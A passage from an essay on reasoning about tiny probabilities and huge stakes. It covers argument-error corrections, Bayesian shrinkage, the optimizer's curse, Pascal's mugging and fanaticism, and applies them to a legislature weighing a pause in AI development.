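We have taken the host's norms for granted so far. A critique of Bostrom's paper from 2026 puts the assumptions behind them in order, so that each depends on the ones before it. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is conditional on the rows above it being true.

| Rung | What it assumes | A reason for doubt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Our idea of rationality fits advanced aliens and AIs | Minds can suit their surroundings without reasoning as we do | 80% |
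| Coordination | Some of them can coordinate across vast distances, perhaps acausally | Messages take ages, and nobody can easily verify a promise | 50% |
| Preferences | They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large | Some may hide, stay at home or not care | 50% |
| Normativity | Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons | A rule that holds only because the strong impose it is domination | 40% |
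| Discoverability | A superintelligence could find out what they are | It may need observations that it cannot get | 50% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the column gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4%, even though each one is at least 40%.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps gives the right answer only if each step is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Judging each step separately works only if the steps are independent, and these are not. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced minds everywhere become much alike, in which case each step has a probability of 90%, and a 70% chance that they don't, in which case each has a probability of 30%. Judged separately, each step has a probability of 48%, and multiplying five of those together gives about 2.5%. The correct figure is 0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵, or about 18%, which is seven times higher.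 Dividing an argument into more steps and lowering the probability of each a little can also make it look weak.

Dependence between the premises can also lower their combined probability. If a host coordinates easily because one member dominates the rest, its norms are less likely to bind us morally, though we might still be wise to obey it. Some routes to the conclusion don't require every premise; a lone simulator, for example, doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

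The vote depends on two conditions that the critique doesn't list. The host has to want superintelligence here, and this particular pause has to make it noticeably less likely that we ever build it. Suppose a member gives the first condition 60% and the second 10%. Multiplying by both takes her from 4% to 0.24%, or from 18% to about 1.1%, before she subtracts anything for hosts that would welcome a pause spent on alignment. At an initial risk of 20%, 0.07% is enough to cancel the benefit of the pause, so either figure would decide her vote if the host punished delay by destroying us. Bostrom doesn't suggest that it would, and he gives no figure for the harm its disapproval would do.

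## Allow for the chance that the argument is wrong

The figures for the cosmic host, 0.24% and 1.1%, came from multiplying a chain of guesses, and they are meaningful only if the chain has the right structure. The adviser may have left out a step or misunderstood how two steps connect. The best-known way to allow for such mistakes comes from a dispute about whether physics experiments might destroy the Earth.

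Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. The report's figure is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, P(not A) is the probability that it has a serious flaw, and P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe if it does. If P(not A) and P(X | not A) are both one in a thousand, then P(X) is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, P(X | not A)P(not A).

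The chance that the report's argument is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database, but the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, according to one statistical model. Even that is a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, since many of them are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake.

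Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction, and in 1954 the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that its theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

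### The collider

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

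The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, we wouldn't be here to ask, as with hostile aliens. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. They put the corrected risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main worry was black holes. Suppose we would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.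 According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure, whatever the merits of the physics.

The 0.15% is the weakest part of this criticism. A flaw in a proof of safety only returns us to what we believed about the experiment's danger before we read the proof, and people could reasonably disagree about that. The CERN analysis also had three arguments. Black holes should evaporate, black holes that didn't evaporate should be unable to shed their electric charge, and if they could shed it, the survival of dense stars would limit how fast they could grow. Each later argument matters only if the ones before it fail, so the three together are considerably stronger than any one of them.

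### Error cuts both ways

The formula lowers confidence in the adviser's conclusion. Suppose the pause has an extra 1% chance of provoking a shutdown if the argument is sound, and a member gives it a one in ten chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she sees no reason to think that simulators dislike delay more than haste, so the second term adds nothing. The extra chance falls to 0.1%, which is still above the 0.07% that would cancel the pause's benefit at an initial risk of 20%.

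It also limits how far her colleagues can go in the other direction. One of them might argue that the extra chance is only one in a trillion. If there is a 1% chance that he has made a mistake, and a 0.1% extra chance of shutdown if he has, the figure rises to one in 100,000. That is ten million times his estimate but still much too small to matter. The figure would reach 0.07% only if the extra chance given a mistake were 7%.

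This need not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The members therefore need to estimate how much more likely a disaster is with the pause than without it. General doubt about our understanding of the universe applies equally to both.

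### Estimates with noise in them

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks multiplying a rough estimate by the chance that it is right is usually the wrong way to correct it. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) sets out his alternative, with mathematics by Dario Amodei. In this method, we start with a prior, meaning what we believed before seeing the estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

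A beer-rating site does something similar by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. A beer with a single five-star review then scores 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88.

For expected values, Karnofsky assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, or bell curves. The spread of a bell curve is its standard deviation, and about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the prior has an average of zero and a standard deviation of d, and the estimate is X with an error of standard deviation s, the adjusted value is

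X × d²/(d² + s²).

With d = 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if s is 1, to 1 if s is 3, and to about 0.1 if s is 10.

The members could apply this to the simulators' motives. The extra chance of shutdown was 2% times the simulators' leaning, which is the chance that they punish delay minus the chance that they punish haste. Suppose the adviser estimates the leaning at 20 percentage points, while the members had expected it to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

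| Standard deviation of the adviser's error | Adjusted leaning | Extra chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 20 points | 0.40% |
| 5 points | 16 points | 0.32% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.20% |
| 20 points | 4 points | 0.08% |
| 50 points | 0.8 points | 0.015% |

If the initial risk is 20%, the argument barely holds with an error of 20 points and fails with an error of 50. Probably no one could know the motives of hypothetical simulators to within 20 points.

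The adjustment is appropriate only if the adviser hasn't already made it. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that people often temper an estimate with their own prior before announcing it, so adjusting it again may count the same scepticism twice. The members should therefore ask how the adviser arrived at 20 points. If the adviser first thought of 60 and then used common sense to lower it, the adviser has already made some of the adjustment.

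### The most impressive of many arguments

The adviser has moved from simulators to aliens to distant legislatures, and may have considered and discarded many more arguments. This is a problem even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when we choose the option with the highest estimate, we should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the second is usually part of the reason.

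Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85. With 30 options it will be about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. So an honest adviser who reads 30 worthless arguments and presents the most impressive one will seem to have found a good argument.

The problem gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. If ten ordinary considerations have errors of about 1 unit, ten arcane ones have errors of about 100, and all twenty are actually worth nothing, the best ordinary one will look as if it is worth about 1.5 units and the best arcane one about 150. A member who acts on the largest number will nearly always act on an arcane argument. Comparing them informally doesn't avoid the problem, as *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*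 (2019) observes, because choosing whatever feels most important is still choosing the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler recommend much the same remedy as Karnofsky, shrinking every estimate towards a prior before comparing them. Their paper also provided an unintended example of argument error. It gave the expected disappointment for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart as 0.22. A *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised this to 0.54 because their simulation had contained a mistake. The general conclusion survived, but the problem was more than twice as bad as they had thought.

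### A larger prize defeats a fixed discount

In the opening example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units reduced the value of the pause from 40 to −960. Suppose the members decide that the adviser's reasoning has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sound. The expected loss falls from 1,000 units to 1, and the pause is worth 39. But the adviser can reply that the loss would be a trillion units, which returns the value of the pause to −960.

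In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell examines this difficulty in a dialogue about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no credible evidence promises a reward so vast that paying him maximizes expected value. Half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart, so he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whichever kind he thinks he has met. This halves his estimate for muggers who strike him as the more honest kind but multiplies it by about 5,000 for those who strike him as the less honest kind, so allowing for error makes the shadiest muggers more persuasive.

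Russell then tries a more realistic model. Pascal's prior centres on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and his errors have a standard deviation of three. In the dialogue, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. That figure seems to be a mistake, since you get it by using the inverse of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in the last step instead of the variance itself. With the variance, Pascal should *multiply* the estimate by about 2.6. Russell's main conclusion doesn't depend on this number, because with any finite correction Pascal should still hand over his wallet if the mugger promises enough.

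### When the discount can grow with the claim

Karnofsky answers the mugging by arguing that larger claims usually come with larger errors. If the prior has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X has an error of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. A flat 99.99% discount would instead make the claim of 10 worth 0.001 and the claim of 1,000 worth 0.1, which favours the larger claim.

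This works only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. If the error stays at 100, the adjustment divides every claim by 10,001, and a larger prize again makes the argument stronger. So the members should ask where the number came from. An adviser who replaces a billion with a trillion without a new reason has shown that the error is at least as large as the figure. When an astronomer doubles an estimate of the number of galaxies after a better survey, the change doesn't show that the error is that large.

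Much also depends on the bell curve, which makes a value ten standard deviations from the average about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than an average one. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that nobody has grounds for such confidence, and that a prior with more room for extreme values would shrink large claims much less. Ord made a similar point in the comments under GiveWell's post. Karnofsky had criticised *Probing the Improbable* for suggesting that even a 90% chance of being wrong about its method would leave a large correction in place. Ord replied that this was sound Bayesian reasoning, and that a bell curve wasn't appropriate for either the collider or the mugger case.

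If a claim is either true or worthless, a larger prize strengthens the adviser's case unless the claim's probability falls at least as fast as the prize grows. Robin Hanson has suggested why it might. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, few of those N people can be in that person's position, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is in it is about one in N. Multiplying that chance by N lives cancels the N, so a larger N doesn't raise the expected value.

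Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging", calls this a leverage penalty. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Pascal's Muggle* why an ordinary preference for simple hypotheses isn't enough. That preference halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it, but a short description can specify an enormous number. For instance, a googolplex is ten to the power of a googol, and a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

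He objects to the penalty because it can make strong evidence useless. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, then tears open the sky and offers to rearrange the planets. Someone who initially gave the offer a one in a googolplex chance of being real would still be certain that it was false, because no experience a human brain can have is strong enough evidence to overcome those odds. They would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that we could have a googolplex descendants.

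Yudkowsky found a partial fix. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability that the offer is real rises from one in N to a billion in N, and the expected number of lives saved is a billion. Paying then makes sense, and the decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of N. But he was uneasy about handing over money while calling the offer almost infinitely improbable. If he actually saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. He would not pay a mugger who only asked him to imagine it.

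The penalty has little effect on claims about the universe we can see, so it isn't enough to dismiss the argument about the race for galaxies. Yudkowsky estimates that very roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depend on what happens on Earth, and that the prior chance of being among the humans who decide the outcome is around 10⁻⁶⁸. What we see when we look around a room is enough evidence to overcome that low prior, if we take it at face value, because hardly anyone else in the history of the universe would have the same experiences.

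If the adviser says that a trillion simulated worlds depend on this one vote, the penalty reduces the claim to about one world, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the story. The members still face the same argument about simulators' motives, but the figure of a trillion no longer strengthens the adviser's case. The penalty is weaker against acausal influence. If a trillion legislatures do choose alike, all of them are in the same position, so being one of them is not improbable.

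### Judging error without a track record

Nobody knows how often arguments about simulators are right. The members can at least look at how often careful people make mistakes in subjects where others can check their work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits of 50 theorems from that journal, one of the most respected in mathematics, found 7 that were false as stated. Most lacked only a trivial assumption, so the share of conclusions that were wrong was presumably much lower. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an automated system that flagged errors in between 3.6% and 13.6% of mathematics papers, depending on the field. The abstract reports the 3.6% rate but calls 6.1% the lowest in the same sentence, so these rates also call for some caution.

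A member who gives the adviser's argument a 95% chance of being sound is treating speculation about other worlds as roughly as reliable as published mathematics, where definitions are exact and referees can follow every step.

Another method is to test whoever checks the argument. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The legislature's staff could likewise plant errors in the adviser's memo and count how many a checker catches. If the checker catches 71% of the planted errors and also finds five real ones, there were probably about seven real errors, so about two remain. But the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, made by deleting information. An omission is also the most likely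 fault in the adviser's case, such as a motive for simulators that nobody has thought of. Having a second team argue for the opposite conclusion, as Ord and colleagues recommend, is a better way to find omissions.

A member should count each doubt only once. If her 20% probability for the simulation hypothesis already allows for the possibility that computers can't be conscious, that possibility shouldn't also lower her estimate of the chance that the argument is sound.

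### False precision

A very small probability isn't suspicious in itself. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of buildings, which collapse at a rate of perhaps one per million structure-years or less. People can estimate that rate by counting buildings and collapses. A figure is falsely precise when no evidence behind it could distinguish it from a very different figure. For example, nobody has evidence that could distinguish the 51.75% chance of simulators punishing delay, which the adviser needed earlier, from an even chance.

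Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose a member says that the extra chance of shutdown is somewhere between one in a trillion and one in ten, and thinks every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely. Her middle value is about one in three million, but her average, which expected value uses, is 0.4%. If she lowers the top of the range to one in a hundred, the average falls to 0.04%. At an initial risk of 20%, an average of 0.4% is enough to reject the pause, but 0.04% isn't. The average mostly reflects where she happened to set the top of the range, even though it looks like an estimate.

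She would still have to choose even if she refused to use numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to working with rough expert probabilities. She can, however, ask the easier question of whether the extra chance is clearly above or below the level that would change her vote. At an initial risk of 50%, that level is 3.8%, and both of her averages are far below it, so she can vote for the pause without deciding between them. At an initial risk of 20%, the level lies between the two averages, and she might reasonably say that she has only a range, not a single probability.

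## Test whether huge stakes are deciding the matter

An expected value depends on a probability and a stake, and so far the members have mostly questioned the probability. They can quickly test whether the size of the stake is deciding the matter by dividing the claimed prize or loss by a thousand, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the recommendation stays the same.

The dramatic version of the adviser's argument fails the test. If the possible loss is a million units instead of a billion, the expected loss is 1 unit, and the pause is worth 39 instead of −960.

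An argument can fail the test and still be sound. The ordinary case for the pause fails it too, because a 1% chance of averting a 5-unit disaster is worth far less than the 10 units of harm that the pause causes. Home insurance would also fail, but the owner of a $300,000 house needn't worry, because she knows it isn't really worth $300. When an argument fails, the members should ask whether, for all anyone knows, the true stake could be a thousand times smaller. If the feared disaster is that AI kills everyone, they can at least count the people, whereas the adviser's billion didn't come from counting anything.

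An argument can also pass this test because its starting number was much larger than it needed to be. In the acausal example, a member should vote against the pause only if there are more than 10 million distant agents. If the adviser claims there are 10¹⁵, dividing by a thousand leaves a trillion, and the recommendation stands. It is better to keep dividing until the recommendation changes. Here that takes a factor of 100 million, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 10¹⁵ such agents from 10⁷.

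The conclusions of some arguments hardly depend on the numbers used. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying his figures actually gives 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the value he stated, but the error doesn't change his conclusion.

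The argument about the race for galaxies passes the test for a better reason. Delay and safety work affect the same galaxies, so the comparison between delay and safety work stays the same even if every galaxy is worth a thousand times less.

### The mugger's method

Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* gives a version in which a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. If you give him one chance in a trillion of telling the truth, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives. If the prize were a thousand times smaller, you would still expect to save one life, which is an excellent return on pocket change. If it were another million times smaller, the offer would look poor, but the mugger could make it attractive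 again by naming a larger number.

In Bostrom's version, the victim has to estimate the chance that the mugger will keep his word, before hearing what he promises. The mugger then only has to choose a large enough prize. The adviser can likewise name a large enough loss if members agree on a probability for vengeful simulators before asking how much those simulators might destroy.

### What fanaticism is

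It is easy to call someone a fanatic for taking long shots seriously, but philosophers use the word for a precise claim. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it roughly as follows:

For any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is some finite good y such that having probability p of getting y is better than getting x for certain.

Negative fanaticism is the same claim about losses. For any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is so large that losing x for certain is better than a chance p of losing y. The adviser's argument is of this kind, since the adviser asks the members to give up the benefit of the pause to avoid a small chance of something far worse.

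Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good outcomes can be is a fanatic, because a probability p of a prize worth more than x/p always beats a certain gain of x, however small p is. Kosonen illustrates this with charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. One charity saves a single life for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or 10 lives on average, and most of us can accept that it is better. But a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people also saves 10 lives on average, so it too ranks above saving one life for certain.

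The definition requires only that *some* prize is large enough. The adviser's billion may not be, so a member could accept fanaticism and still think the adviser's figures are too small.

### Fifty thousand good trades

It is hard to say where the reasoning that leads to fanaticism goes wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

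| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 692 | 10⁶⁹² | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.67% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good and multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Yet someone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Kosonen points out that she could have stopped after ten trades, with a 99% chance of living ten billion years.

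The adviser can build a similar chain for the legislature. Suppose the members would reject the pause, which is worth 40 units, if it were certain to cause a further loss of 50. A 99.9% chance of losing 500 seems worse, and a 99.8% chance of losing 5,000 seems worse still. After fifty thousand such steps, they reject the pause because of a chance below one in 10²¹ of a far larger loss.

One of three possible responses is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.

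The second is to refuse one of the trades. They call this timidity, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. If each trade lowers the probability by only 0.001%, the chain needs about 4.8 million trades instead of 50,000, but the timid person still has to refuse one of them. The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be.

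The third is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who rejects it can approve every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could then charge her a little to swap the last ticket for the first, and offer the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, nor are most philosophers who have written about fanaticism since.

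### Why distant lives seem to support fanaticism

The best arguments for fanaticism don't assume that we should maximise expected value. One of them, in Kosonen's presentation, starts from a choice on Earth between a safe option that creates one happy life and a risky one that has a small chance of creating many. Suppose the risky option has a 10% chance of creating 11 happy lives and otherwise creates none. On a planet 500 light years away, which we can't affect, the number of happy lives is also uncertain. It is zero if our gamble would pay off, which has a probability of 10%. Otherwise it is a number from 1 to 10, and each of those has a probability of 9%. Adding the two places together gives these totals:

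| Total number of happy lives | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The risky option differs only in moving one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. It is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If what happens on a planet we can't affect should make no difference to our choice, the risky option must also be better without the planet. The argument leads to fanaticism because the same construction works for a chance of one in a million, if the gamble can create a million and one lives and the planet has a million possible populations.

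The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson develops this idea by arguing that people who reject fanaticism may face the Egyptology objection, which critics had already raised against the view that we should raise average happiness. On that view, whether to have a child depends on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Similarly, if people who reject fanaticism put a ceiling on the total value of the world, for instance, they need to know how much the lives of ancient Egyptians contributed toward it.

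They could avoid this by insisting that known facts about the distant past make no difference. Wilkinson's Indology objection is aimed at them. Suppose you think a long shot is no better than a sure good, and you are very unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the long shot combined with the unknown history stochastically dominates the sure good combined with the same history, so you have to prefer the long shot. But if you learned the true history, you would stop preferring it, whatever that history was. You would therefore know in advance that years of research would change your mind, and in which direction. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

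The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper raises a more practical objection. Some ways of rejecting fanaticism make our judgements so sensitive to tiny changes in probability that we would need arbitrarily precise estimates. A member who can't tell whether the extra chance of shutdown is 0.4% or 0.04% can't provide them.

### Small changes to a middling risk

Real decisions about risk rarely involve choosing between a sure thing and a long shot, as these examples do. Tarsney observes that humanity might survive without our help and might die out despite it. We can slightly change a probability that is already substantial. The pause is typical, since it lowers a 20% risk by about one percentage point.

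People who dislike fanaticism presumably also want to resist it in cases like these. They would then say we should always choose a large enough sure improvement over a small enough change in probability, whatever the stakes. Tarsney shows that a series of such choices can make the world certain to end up worse. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, each at level 1,001, where each level is one such improvement. The first policy raises every future by one level, then drops one of them by 1,001 levels. That is a sure gain in exchange for a 0.1% chance of a great loss, so a thorough opponent of fanaticism accepts it. Each later policy does the same with a different future. After 1,000 policies, every future has gained 1,000 levels and lost 1,001, so the world is certain to be at level 1,000, one level lower than where it started.

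One can avoid preferring each step and yet preferring the start to the finish only by denying that every outcome could be a little better, or that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one. Neither denial is attractive. This argument seems to me stronger than the devil's trades, since it requires only that preferences never run in a circle, not full transitivity. It also applies directly to the legislature, where a member who dismisses every change of 0.1% in the risk of disaster, one bill at a time, could help to make disaster certain.

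In the same paper, Tarsney suggests that we may have no settled preference between some sure goods and some long shots, and he doesn't conclude that we must be fanatics. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. If he is right, two members who agree on every estimate could rationally vote differently.

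### The St Petersburg game

The main case against fanaticism comes from a gambling puzzle about 300 years old. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then creates 2 happy lives if that took one flip, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. The chances of these results are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so the expected number of lives is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet the game always ends with a finite number, so an expected value maximiser prefers the unplayed game to any result it could have.

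Fanatics who don't maximise expected value have the same problem. For them, each prize in the game can be made so large that a small chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The whole game is then better than any of its prizes.

Kosonen explains how someone could exploit this. Suppose you own a slightly better game, which always creates one more life than the standard one. Once you learn how many lives it has created, you will pay $100 to exchange that result for a new play of the standard game, because you prefer the game to any finite number of lives. If you foresee this, you will pay $50 beforehand to be barred from exchanging, even though you could keep what you have for free by not exchanging it.

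Russell uses the game to show that the arguments from distant lives prove too much. He compares two standard games, one here and one on the distant planet, which pay out on the same coin flips, with two slightly worse games. Each worse game has the same chances but creates one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on), so each standard game is better by stochastic dominance. If distant events don't matter to local choices, the two standard games together must also be better than the two worse ones.

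But a second coin can link the worse games. If it lands heads, the worse game here creates a single life, and the worse game on the planet creates one fewer than twice as many lives as a standard game. If it lands tails, they swap roles. Each worse game still has the right chances, but their combined total equals that of the two standard games however the coins land. So the two standard games are not better, and at least one of the principles is false in general.

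Wilkinson's Indology objection has a similar problem. It relies on the principle that one option can't be better than another if it would be no better whatever you learned. The game with one extra life is better than the standard game by stochastic dominance. But however the game with the extra life turns out, a fanatic will think the result worse than an unplayed standard game. Fanaticism therefore violates the principle that Wilkinson uses to support it.

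Fanatics can retreat to a weaker principle, either that distant events don't matter when only finitely many outcomes are possible or, as Kosonen suggests, that they don't matter when they are statistically independent of our choice. Both principles avoid the trick with the second coin and still lead to fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone should believe the finite principle once the general one has failed, since the reason for believing both was the same. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he calls every consistent view very strange.

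A member can't avoid this problem by being unsure about fanaticism. Suppose she is 99% confident that it is false, and hedges between theories as *The Evidentialist's Wager* recommends. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on approaches like this, someone with any confidence in recklessness has to act recklessly. At 1% confidence, the adviser's expected loss of 1,000 units counts as only 10, so the member still supports the pause. But a large enough claimed loss outweighs this discount, just as it outweighed the fixed discount for argument error. A member who wants to avoid this result needs another way to handle uncertainty about principles.

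### Must a fanatic pay the mugger?

Even a committed fanatic may have reasons not to pay the mugger. Paying one mugger attracts others, and the money might do more good elsewhere. A larger promise may also be less likely to be true, as the leverage penalty implies. The first two reasons fail if the mugger promises enough.

Kaczmarek proposes another defence, which depends on how far-fetched the mugger's story is. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she will release the medicine if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the mugger, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, but it would fit our understanding of the world, whereas a spell that works in another dimension would overturn that understanding.

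Kaczmarek's first idea, that we may ignore possibilities far enough from the world as we understand it, is dangerous. Suppose you have built a device that will destroy the world if one leading theory of physics is true and do nothing if its rival is true, and you find the theories equally plausible. If the rival is true, the disaster is an outlandish possibility, but you obviously shouldn't switch the device on. He therefore counts an event as outlandish only if it occurs solely in pictures of the world that you scarcely believe, even taken together. He thinks a rational person may ignore such events but doesn't have to.

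This draft gives the fanatic a reasonable excuse for keeping her change, but a fanatic who uses it will rarely behave like one, because prizes large enough to outweigh extremely small probabilities will usually be outlandish too. The draft also does little to answer the adviser. Kaczmarek treats being a brain in a vat as outlandish, and one might say the same of being simulated. But while Schwarz gives the simulation hypothesis a negligible probability, a member who gives it 20% can't say that she scarcely believes it.

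### When the stakes are infinite

Infinite payoffs are a problem even for people who accept fanaticism. The coin-toss objection to Pascal's wager probably applies to the pause too. If people have an 80% chance of an infinitely long happy life without the pause and an 81% chance with it, expected value can't rank the two options because it is infinite for both. Bostrom avoided this problem by leaving arcane considerations out of his model.

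If infinitely bad outcomes are possible as well, an option's expected value may be infinity minus infinity, which has no definite answer.

One obvious repair is to compare the chances of the infinite prize first and use finite outcomes only to break ties. In the baseline model, at an initial risk of 20%, a six-month pause improves the odds of a good launch but gives people another six months in which to die of something else. Someone alive today has an 80% chance of reaching the good future without the pause and an 80.02% chance with it, so the pause is still slightly better. An added shutdown risk of about 0.025% now cancels its benefit, compared with 0.07% when the prize was 1,400 years. The threshold is lower because about six of the nine months that the pause added to expected life were ordinary months lived during the pause, which count for nothing next to an infinite prize.

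The lost output, the late medicines and the risk of war also count for nothing unless they change the chance of reaching the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this being "infinity-obsessed" and argue that reckless theories lead to it, whether or not those theories use expected value. They aren't sure how often this would change what we do in ordinary situations, but it would greatly change our reasons. A member might vote for the same pause as before, but tell her constituents that their jobs and health had mattered only as tiebreakers.

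### Tiny is not the same as unsupported

In debates about AI, people often dismiss an argument as a Pascal's mugging without saying whether they think its probability is tiny or merely unsupported. A probability can be one without the other. The chance that a building will collapse this year is tiny but well supported, while a 50% chance that simulators prefer haste to delay is large but has almost no support. The probability of the mugger's claim is both tiny and unsupported, which may be why people compare so many other arguments to it.

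The adviser's three premises face these objections to different degrees.

| Premise | Is the probability tiny? | Is the estimate unsupported? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators would punish a delay | No. The members' figures allow up to 2% | Yes, above all the claim that they would punish delay rather than haste |
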